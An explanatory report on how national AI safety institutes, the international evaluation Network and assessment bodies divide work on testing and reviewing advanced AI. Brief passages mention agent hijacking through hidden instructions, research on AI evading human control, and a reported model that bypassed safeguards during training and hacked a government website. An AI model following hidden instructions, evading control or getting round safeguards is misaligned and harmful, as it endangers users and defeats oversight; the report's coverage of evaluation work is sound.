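# How national AI safety institutes and international bodies divide the work of AI safety science

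## What are the national institutes and the international bodies?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study how to make them safe. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other governments soon set up their own. Nine countries and the European Union now take part in a network of these institutes, whose staff compare methods and run some tests together. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel instead summarize other people's research for governments.

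The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are not parts of one organisation, though their names may suggest it. There are three layers: national institutes that do testing and research, the Network that links them, and international assessment bodies that review others' findings and pass them on.

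### The institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body or mandated office, whatever its name, that evaluates advanced AI systems and works on the science of their safety. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The FedScoop article *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the American change as a pivot away from "safety".

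*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical organisations, had a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and lacked the power to regulate. Unlike them, the European Union's AI Office also enforces the EU AI Act, the Union's law on AI. Partly for that reason, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the think tank CFG, argues that the Office is not an AI safety institute. However, the Office acts as one internationally, and this report counts it as one because it has a mandate to evaluate.

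Araujo and colleagues take their definition of "advanced" AI from the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI risk. It roughly covers general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the best current ones, plus some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that people fail to control.

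The institutes' main activity is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. The model is the trained program, and the system is the product around it, including its tools, instructions and filters. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, gives them to the model under stated settings, scores the answers and writes up the result. The tasks might involve breaking into a computer network, answering expert questions in chemistry or biology, or carrying out a long series of actions without supervision. Other evaluations test whether a model's safeguards hold when a user tries to bypass them.

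A model's test score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to get a good result. A model that fails a task when first asked may succeed with better instructions, a suitable tool or a few more attempts. Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. Without knowing how much of it they did, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the tester. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure best-case performance or performance in ordinary use, and then report what elicitation they did.

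Developers can give evaluators pre-deployment access, which is access to a model before its public release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements that let CAISI test their models both before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers need such versions because they learn very little about what a model knows if it refuses every question about pathogens, and a user who later defeats the safeguards would have access to that knowledge.

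The British institute has its own agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In April 2026 its staff evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

Organisations outside government also do this work. Any organisation other than the developer that tests a model is a third-party evaluator, and some non-profits were testing models before the first institute existed.

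### The Network

The Network has ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, lists the same members as at the launch in November 2024. In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

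It is a forum, and the testing remains the work of its members. In their founding mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set themselves four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common good practice in testing, which may include joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations
- shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test
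- the inclusion of countries at all levels of development

Almost all of these commitments include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members can decide case by case how far to cooperate.

In a joint testing exercise, several members run the same kind of evaluation and compare their methods and results. Technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in time for the launch. The members have since also begun writing guidance, and by the Seoul meeting they had completed their first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators.

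### The assessment bodies

An international assessment body reviews existing research and reports on it to governments, without doing the research itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a well-known example, and AI has two such bodies.

The older international body is the International AI Safety Report. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit mandated this series, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Olson complained in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that governments had little to say about safety at that summit. The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which has 40 expert members and covers more than safety. The United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* gives its task as assessing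 how AI is transforming people's lives.

### Two ways to validate a finding

Validation means checking a finding before anyone relies on it. People use the word for two quite different activities.

Suppose an institute reports that a model completed 40 out of 100 hacking tasks. A second team could validate the result by repeating the test with the same model, tasks and settings. If the second team gets 25, then something in the set-up that the first team did not write down affects the result. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, listed the effect of small differences in method among the main lessons of the Network's first joint exercise. The members have since agreed that evaluators should report their methods and choices fully enough for others to replicate the results.

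Alternatively, a group of experts could read the institute's report alongside the other work on the subject and judge whether the 100 tasks resemble real attacks, how large the uncertainty is, and whether other researchers have found the same result. This is validation by review, the kind the assessment bodies do.

Repeating a test and reviewing its write-up catch different errors, so neither replaces the other. A badly designed test can give the same misleading answer every time, so repeating it won't reveal the flaw, though a careful reviewer might notice it. But a reviewer who sees only the write-up will miss an error in the scoring software. Reviewers also need only a publication, while anyone who wants to repeat a test needs the model. If the original test used an unreleased version without safeguards, very few people can get it.

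### From Bletchley to the United Nations

The institutes began as a British project. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus its work on the most capable models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute in November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, 28 governments and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Safety Report's mandate also comes from the Bletchley summit.

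Six months later, on 21 May 2024, a smaller group met in Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declared a shared ambition to build an international network. The signatories also said they intended to use assessments "such as the International AI Safety Report" to guide and align their policies. So they already had both kinds of work in mind, with institutes exchanging evaluations and data sets and an assessment providing a shared account of the science.

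The Network started in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its membership differs slightly from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy signed but are not members in their own right, and Kenya is a member even though it did not sign.

The UN Panel has a different origin. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy adopted at the 2024 Summit of the Future, UN member states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Its members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and the UN scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July 2026.

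### Why the layers are separate

Neither the Seoul Statement nor the Network's mission statement sets out this division of labour as a plan, but there are good practical reasons for it, starting with what testing requires.

Testing needs skilled staff, computing power and access to the models, and even the institutes run short of these. France's institute wrote its 2026 paper for the Network on what evaluators should do first when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. Access is probably the hardest to get from outside a government. Araujo and colleagues thought that government status had likely helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refuses a voluntary request may face a binding rule later. They added that the institutes may also get sensitive information from other agencies. CAISI's agreements with developers even provide for testing in classified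 environments. It seems unlikely that a developer would give an international panel of 40 people an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, or that an intelligence agency would brief them on what to look for.

An assessment that every country will accept needs the backing of many countries and distance from any one of them. A national institute cannot offer that, and some openly serve their own country's interests. NIST explained in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the Network to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for US interests there. This is normal for a national agency, but it gives governments outside the group, most obviously China's, a reason to hesitate before treating the Network's conclusions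 as neutral.

Broad participation is hard to get even for a statement of principle. In November 2026 President Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies to sign a "Paris Call" on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the signatories promised a common evaluation framework that would draw on the Network's work, and a public repository of non-sensitive results. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted only six countries among them. Neither the United States nor China signed. The UN Panel has a better claim to breadth because its mandate comes from the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat.

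The layers have separate tasks, but they are only partly separate in who does the work. The think tank CFG listed the "State of Science Report", the early name of the Safety Report, among the things the British institute organised. So an institute that produces evidence also helped run an assessment of such evidence. That does not make the assessment biased, and Bengio is not a British official.

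| Layer | Main task | Who takes part | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Test advanced AI systems and research their safety | Government technical staff, with access that developers grant | Evaluation results, research and testing tools |
| The Network | Compare methods and agree on good practice | Institutes and offices of nine countries and the EU | Joint testing exercises and shared guidance |
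| International assessment bodies | Review existing research and report on it to governments | The experts of the Safety Report, under Bengio, and the 40 members of the UN Panel | Published assessments of the evidence |

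## What does each national institute do itself?

When Araujo and colleagues described the "first wave" of AI safety institutes in October 2024, the British, American and Japanese institutes were meant to do much the same work. The study divided that work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to all three. An institute's researchers would develop a test, standards bodies could turn it into a common procedure, and governments that used the same test could more easily compare their findings about a model.

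In practice, the British, American and Japanese institutes already differed. All three had announced work on evaluations, but only the British one had published much of it. The American one had detailed plans, about a dozen staff and $10 million. The Japanese one had said that it would do no research and development and planned to adopt tests developed abroad. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU and Canada to end up in a similar position to Japan, because they had less money and talent and less access to the leading companies. CFG described Japan's institute differently in its own 2024 comparison, listing research and development as the institute's only role.

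The study also recorded criticisms of the model. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, objected that developers can game benchmarks and that testing an AI model in isolation reveals little about its effects where people use it. American interest groups worried that a focus on safety would hold back innovation. Others feared that the institutes would grow too close to companies whose goodwill they depended on. Araujo and colleagues worried that because every institute was running general evaluations with nothing specific to its country, each new institute would probably add less than the last.

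Since then, the members' work has diverged. The British and American institutes now focus more on national security, the EU's AI Office can now fine developers, and most of the others have taken on narrower roles.

### The United Kingdom: AI Security Institute

The British institute does a wider range of tasks than any other member. It is a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report, DSIT (2026) stated that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had grown to over 100 technical staff.

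Its funding has grown too. In 2024 it had about £100 million to last until 2030. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, put the annual budget at about £66 million before that increase.

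Much of the money pays for testing. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute also publishes some of its findings, and its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. Its evaluation software, Inspect, is open source, so other institutes can use the same framework instead of building their own. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point, though the department is assessing its own work. Free software of this kind is probably the easiest way for a large institute to help a small one.

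The institute also does basic research. Some of its staff study which abilities would help an AI system evade human control, and how likely models are to act against their instructions. Others have worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case makes the developer's reasoning explicit, so an evaluator can challenge the weakest step.

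It also funds outside research. The Alignment Project, a consortium that funds work on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them, is distributing up to £27 million, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first grantees joined in February 2026. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that a separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems.

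**The change of name.** Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), said "security" better described the priorities the team had "always focussed on", including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute's work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of the department would handle.

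Kyle's claim of continuity was mostly fair. In early 2024 the institute was already testing models for help with cyber attacks and for expert knowledge of chemistry and biology. But its remit did change slightly. A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, and the institute would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Research on loss of control continued, though the word "security" might suggest otherwise. The statement cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that some risks may come from the models and not only from the people who misuse them.

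The institute's later involvement in international standards may matter more for the division of labour. In 2024 it left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, a programme led by the Alan Turing Institute. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Office also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

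The institute has unusual reach inside its own government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI the same day.

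However, advice cannot stop a release. In a Commons debate in May 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduced, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal and that conversations about further policy continued. The institute may still have tested well, since it had no authority to act on any result, but the case shows that any enforcement of its findings has to come from British ministers and regulators.

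The institute also shares the field with other bodies at home. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) listed £40 million in the October Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Testing models and investigating incidents may therefore become jobs for different teams.

### The United States: Center for AI Standards and Innovation

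The American institute, CAISI, also tests in depth, though its own budget is much smaller. It is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. Its $10 million for 2024/25 came through NIST's annual funding, which Congress sets, so CFG thought this funding was more exposed to politics than the British institute's. The Mint column still put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year in 2026.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The old institute had aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination. The Commerce Department made CAISI the government's main point of contact for companies that want their systems tested. It told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to compare foreign AI systems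 with American ones. CAISI was also to guard against what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

After the change, CAISI kept testing for dangerous capabilities, but it dropped the wider language of safety and gave much more weight to comparisons with foreign rivals. For example, its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost and security. One part tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. This is a useful safety finding about models that people all over the world can download. It also suits the agency's brief to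 promote American AI, which is a reason for another institute to repeat the test, but not to dismiss the finding.

CAISI has no power to compel developers. It made its first voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Unlike the British institute, it has worked on guidance from the start. Its July 2024 draft on misuse risk advised developers on how to identify likely attackers, set risk thresholds and protect their models from theft. Other countries can follow such guidance without a treaty, as Japan did when it aligned its AI guidelines for business with an earlier NIST framework.

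CAISI's budget of $10 million is too small to fund a grant programme on the scale of the Alignment Project. But the American and British institutes probably differ less in testing capacity than in budget. CAISI can draw on NIST's existing staff, and in November 2024 its predecessor set up a taskforce with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, to test AI models for national security risks. CAISI doesn't need to hire all the nuclear or biological experts it uses if it can borrow them from other departments.

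### The European Union: AI Office

The AI Office is the only one of the ten that can punish a developer. It is part of the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy and began with €46.5 million reallocated from existing budgets. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, though only one of the Office's units is devoted to AI safety.

Its authority comes from the EU AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

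The duties came first and the powers to enforce them a year later. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to go through a series of steps:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and other information.
2. If the information is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access, which may extend to the source code.
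3. It can ask the provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Office's most important publication is a Code of Practice, released in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act. A company that refuses has to show this another way, which Araujo and colleagues expected to be more work. The code therefore influences what companies do, although signing is voluntary.

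Because of these powers, a developer that shows the Office a worrying result risks an investigation, whereas showing it to the British institute risks only unwelcome advice. CFG worried in 2024 that combining enforcement with scientific work would make it hard for the Office to win companies' trust. It also pointed out that the Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist 104 days after its launch, while the American institute had named its head of AI safety within 74 days. CFG suggested that the Office stick to enforcement and leave the science to a new institution. Araujo and colleagues saw an advantage in combining the two, because a regulator with its own technical staff may write better rules.

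The Office has had its powers for only months, too short a time to judge who was right. But a legal right to examine a model is little use without people who know what to look for. In 2025 the Commission invited outside organisations to bid for about €9 million of contracts to help evaluate risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. This is a sensible way to start, but it means the one member that can compel access relies partly on others to use that access.

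### The other seven members

**Japan.** The Japan AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Both comparisons from 2024 described its funding as unclear. It describes itself as a hub that gathers the latest information from industry and universities. In September 2024 it published two guides, one on what an AI safety evaluation should cover and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It has also matched Japan's business guidelines to NIST's framework point by point, so that a company following one can see how much of the other it already meets.

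**Singapore.** In May 2024 the government made an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million. It works on testing, safer model design and ways of showing where AI-generated content comes from, but it cannot regulate. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that supports it, published the results of a red-teaming challenge in February 2025. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce culturally biased answers, in English and in languages of the region. Such a test needs people who recognise local stereotypes, and computing power cannot replace them.

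**Canada.** The Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI, opened in November 2024 within the federal ministry of innovation and industry, with C$50 million in government funding over five years. It is closer to a research funder than to a testing laboratory. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs a programme for independent academics, while the National Research Council carries out projects that the government has chosen. This arrangement suits Canada because it has many AI researchers but few frontier developers.

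**France.** In 2024 the French candidate for a safety institute was an AI Evaluation Center run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national metrology laboratory. Since January 2025 both have belonged to INESIA, the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, along with the national cybersecurity agency and a government team of digital-platform experts. INESIA is a partnership, not a new legal body, and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer it. Araujo and colleagues had guessed that France might start a second wave of institutes with more interest in innovation. The choice of steering bodies suggests that France wanted both security and innovation. INESIA's published work includes the 2026 paper on evaluators' priorities.

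**Republic of Korea.** The Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and gives the institute a legal basis. The ministry has the power to enforce the law, so Korea, unlike the EU, separates enforcement from the institute's work.

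**Australia.** The government announced an institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in November 2025, a year after Australia attended the Network's launch. Its National AI Plan set aside A$29.9 million for the institute in December. The institute's job is to monitor and test new AI capabilities and to tell existing regulators where the law may have gaps. It has no enforcement powers.

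**Kenya.** Kenya joined the Network without a dedicated institute, and its ministry for the digital economy has led the country's AI policy. In March 2025 the government published a national AI strategy that runs to 2030. Kenya is the only African member and has helped bring Kiswahili into the Network's joint tests.

| Member | Part in testing | Other main work | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
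| United Kingdom | In depth, often before release | Basic research, grants, advice to ministers | None; voluntary agreements |
| United States | In depth, some of it in classified settings | Guidance and standards | None; voluntary agreements |
| European Union | Can compel access; buys in some tests | Code of practice, enforcement | Information requests, restrictions, fines |
| Japan | Methods more than frontier tests | Guides for business | None |
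| Singapore | Regional languages and cultures | Research on safer design | None |
| Canada | Some, through public researchers | Funding academic research | None |
| France | Through partner agencies | Evaluation methods, coordination | None of its own |
| Republic of Korea | Through a public laboratory | Research, support for national law | Held by the ministry |
| Australia | New | Advice to regulators | None |
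| Kenya | Language and local knowledge | National AI strategy | None |

### Who can test in depth

Funding explains only part of the difference in testing depth. Canada's C$50 million works out at C$10 million a year, which is not far below CAISI's budget. But CAISI is still likely to test in more depth, because most of the leading developers are in its own country and it can borrow experts from other agencies. Britain doesn't have most of the leading developers, but its institute made up for this by starting early and hiring well. Some companies told CFG that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was there first.

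Unlike Britain and the United States, the EU has a right of access to models and doesn't need developers to agree, but it has less experience of testing than either country. If it builds up or buys enough skill, three members will be able to examine a frontier model closely.

The other seven institutes would use their small budgets better on work the British institute can't do than on copying it. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and only people who speak that language well can tell whether the answer would help a criminal. Each institute also knows its own government, and can turn a technical result from abroad into advice that the ministry responsible for hospitals or power stations will act on. Such advice matters even in countries with no frontier developer. In September 2026, as The Straits Times reported, it emerged that an OpenAI model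 had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

But this arrangement leaves most members dependent on the priorities of two governments, which can change quickly, as the institutes' renaming in 2025 showed. The British institute does not now count bias among its concerns, and CAISI must give priority to national security risks. A government that worries about how models treat its own minorities or languages will have to organise that testing itself, as Singapore has done.

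## How is the Network run, and how does it agree on methods?

The Network is a voluntary collaboration between institutes that each answer to their own government. It has no treaty and cannot give its members orders. The members have still agreed on a good deal of advice about testing AI models, and they completed their first detailed guidance in July 2026.

### What the members promised

All ten members agreed on a mission statement for the Network's launch in November 2024. In the extract published in NIST's *FACT SHEET*, they call the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They "aim to facilitate" a common technical understanding of AI risks and "intend to encourage" a general approach to AI safety worldwide.

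Words such as "aim" and "intend" create no duty, and neither does the "as appropriate" in most of the commitments. The statement also provides for no budget, secretariat or procedure for settling disagreements. At the launch in San Francisco, the members still had to discuss the Network's governance, its structure and how often to meet.

The Network started with a loose agreement for practical reasons. The members had declared their ambition to build a network only six months earlier, and several had barely set up an institute. Most institutes are small units inside a ministry, an agency or a laboratory, so they could hardly have committed their governments to much. The loose agreement was quick to reach, but it left the Network dependent on what each member chose to contribute.

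For example, the members wrote a joint research agenda on synthetic content, such as fake images and voices, but each funder decided what to pay for. NIST announced at the launch that funders had promised more than $11 million for this research, none of it through a common fund. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute's programme, the United States set aside $3.8 million through its aid agency, and Australia's national science agency put in about $1.4 million a year. Two philanthropies and a fund backed by AI developers promised the rest.

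At their first meeting, the members discussed three topics, which were synthetic content, how to test foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build products), and how to assess the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria are hard to object to, partly because the list doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Cooperation went furthest on testing, which is the subject of the method documents the members published in 2026.

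### An American chair, then a British coordinator

The US AI Safety Institute was the Network's first chair. The members met again in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). By then other members had taken over much of the practical work. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third joint test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Nine members took part, but the United States did not.

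The members confirmed the Network's new name in December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same meeting. The UK government described the role as helping to shape work on rigorous measurement. The AI Security Institute said more specifically that in 2026 it would lead the effort to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance. The title of coordinator, like that of chair, gave its holder no power over the other members.

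The United States gave up the chair but stayed in the Network. In February 2026 NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network and said that the members' emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), produced by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with support from Microsoft, gives one reason for staying. Almost all the developers that would have to follow the EU's rules for the most capable models were American. The EU AI Office might use the Network's methods to work out the details of those rules, so CSIS wanted American officials to take part in the Network. The EU has since written its code of practice, but it still has to decide in each case whether a developer's tests are good enough. The argument therefore still holds, and it fits CAISI's mandate to guard against foreign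 regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

### Why the word "safety" went

The members presented the new name as a return to their main work. According to the British announcement, the change reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", and the Network would focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of making trust the foundation of progress.

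Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the Network's name change a day before the announcement, based on a draft document that also gave a "re-focus" as the reason. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. In May 2026, NIST's AI consortium dropped it too, which FedScoop described as part of a continuing trend away from safety under President Trump.

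The Network's work mostly supports the members' account. The first joint exercise, in 2024, was already about method. The third, a few months before the Network took its new name, dealt with fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information, which are safety problems whatever the Network calls them. Australia also announced a new institute with "safety" in its name a few weeks before the San Diego meeting.

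But the reasons that members give for the work did change. In 2024 NIST introduced the Network as a way to identify and reduce the risks of AI, though it mentioned innovation too. By 2026 the members were writing mainly about trust and adoption, and NIST wanted the Network to promote innovation and American values. This affects what they choose to do next, because a government that wants businesses to adopt AI will ask for different tests from one that fears a catastrophe. The new name probably also made it easier for the American agency to stay, since its government had told it to stop talking about "safety" in the old sense. If so, the new name helped the Network keep the country with most of the leading developers, which seems worth the change as long as dangerous capabilities stay on the agenda.

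### What the members have settled since 2024

Shortly before the launch, researchers at two think tanks, CSIS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, each set out the decisions that the members still had to make. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the Network as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". They thought a more formal structure would make the members feel more responsible for it.

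The Network had no secretariat at the time, so the British and American institutes organised its meetings and shared information among members, sometimes with help from other departments. Adan and colleagues wanted a small central office to do this, with permanent places for Britain and the United States and one to three places that would rotate among the other members. They also considered basing the office in a single institute, giving it to the OECD or the UN, or rotating all the work among members, as the G7 does. The British coordinator's role is closest to the single-institute option. That arrangement is cheap and needed no new organisation, but it ties the Network to one government's budget and interests, which a shared secretariat would have avoided.

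Joint funding has made less progress. Adan and colleagues suggested that members contribute voluntarily at first, and later perhaps according to the size of their economies. The money would have paid for the secretariat and helped members who could not afford to join a project. The members did not announce such a fund in their announcements of December 2025 and July 2026. The lack of a fund matters most to the small institutes, which can send someone to a meeting but may not be able to pay for the computing power and staff a joint test needs.

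On membership, both groups of researchers saw the same trade-off. More countries would bring legitimacy and new knowledge, but they might also slow the technical work. CSIS wanted applicants to show that they could contribute. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers:

- core members, with an established institute and a vote
- associate members, who could join working groups but not vote
- observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations

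Adan and colleagues hoped that the lower tiers would make room for China without requiring the United States to share everything with a rival. China's government could become an associate, or individual Chinese research centres could come as observers. None of this has happened formally. In July 2026 the Network still had its original ten members, which did not include China. Companies and civil society groups did attend the Seoul meeting, however, much as Adan and colleagues had intended for observers.

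In 2024, the Network's default was to decide by consensus or let members opt in to whatever they liked. CSIS warned that consensus can make it hard to act, and argued that the members who put in the most money, time and expertise should get more say. Judging by its publications, the Network seems to have stayed with consensus. When members cannot agree on a point, they publish it as an open question. This avoids a watered-down compromise, but it also lets a member that dislikes an idea keep it on the list of open questions for years.

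The Network has met at close to the six-month intervals that CSIS recommended, with gaps of eight, five and seven months between its meetings in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul. The members also planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They held the San Diego and Seoul meetings alongside machine-learning conferences, where they are more likely to meet people who run evaluations, although CSIS had hoped that the summits would remain the Network's main venue.

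The Network's place among the other international bodies is still unsettled. Adan and colleagues thought the institutes could give the UN's scientific panel technical expertise and speed, and gain legitimacy in return. Finlay (2026) was still calling for such a link that July, in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, and was about to co-lead a session on safe AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI, so she would probably have known of a working link.

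### From discussion to published method

The Network wrote its first guidance in stages over about seven months. At the San Diego meeting, members discussed automated evaluations with researchers and companies. On 13 February 2026 they published two lists, one of points they agreed on and one of open questions. Individual members then wrote about some of these questions, while the Network as a whole worked on the guidance.

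The agreed points are fairly basic. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should describe each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

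The list would not surprise an experienced tester, but it is useful to a ministry that buys an evaluation. If the report leaves out something on the list, the ministry can now ask why and point out that experts from ten governments support the list.

Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an explicit account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. A risk model keeps a test relevant, because a high score in biology is worrying only if there is a plausible route from that ability to an attack. But many evaluators just want to compare models on a public benchmark, and for them a risk model would be extra work with little benefit.

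By the Seoul meeting in July, members had written about three of the five open questions, as the AI Security Institute reported.

| Open question in February 2026 | Member's post by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models? | None in the Seoul summary |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | France |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None in the Seoul summary |
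| How should evaluators test whole systems? | Singapore |

The French advice is that an evaluator should first ask who will use the test result and which result would change what that person does next, then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. The Canadian post argues for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help an attacker.

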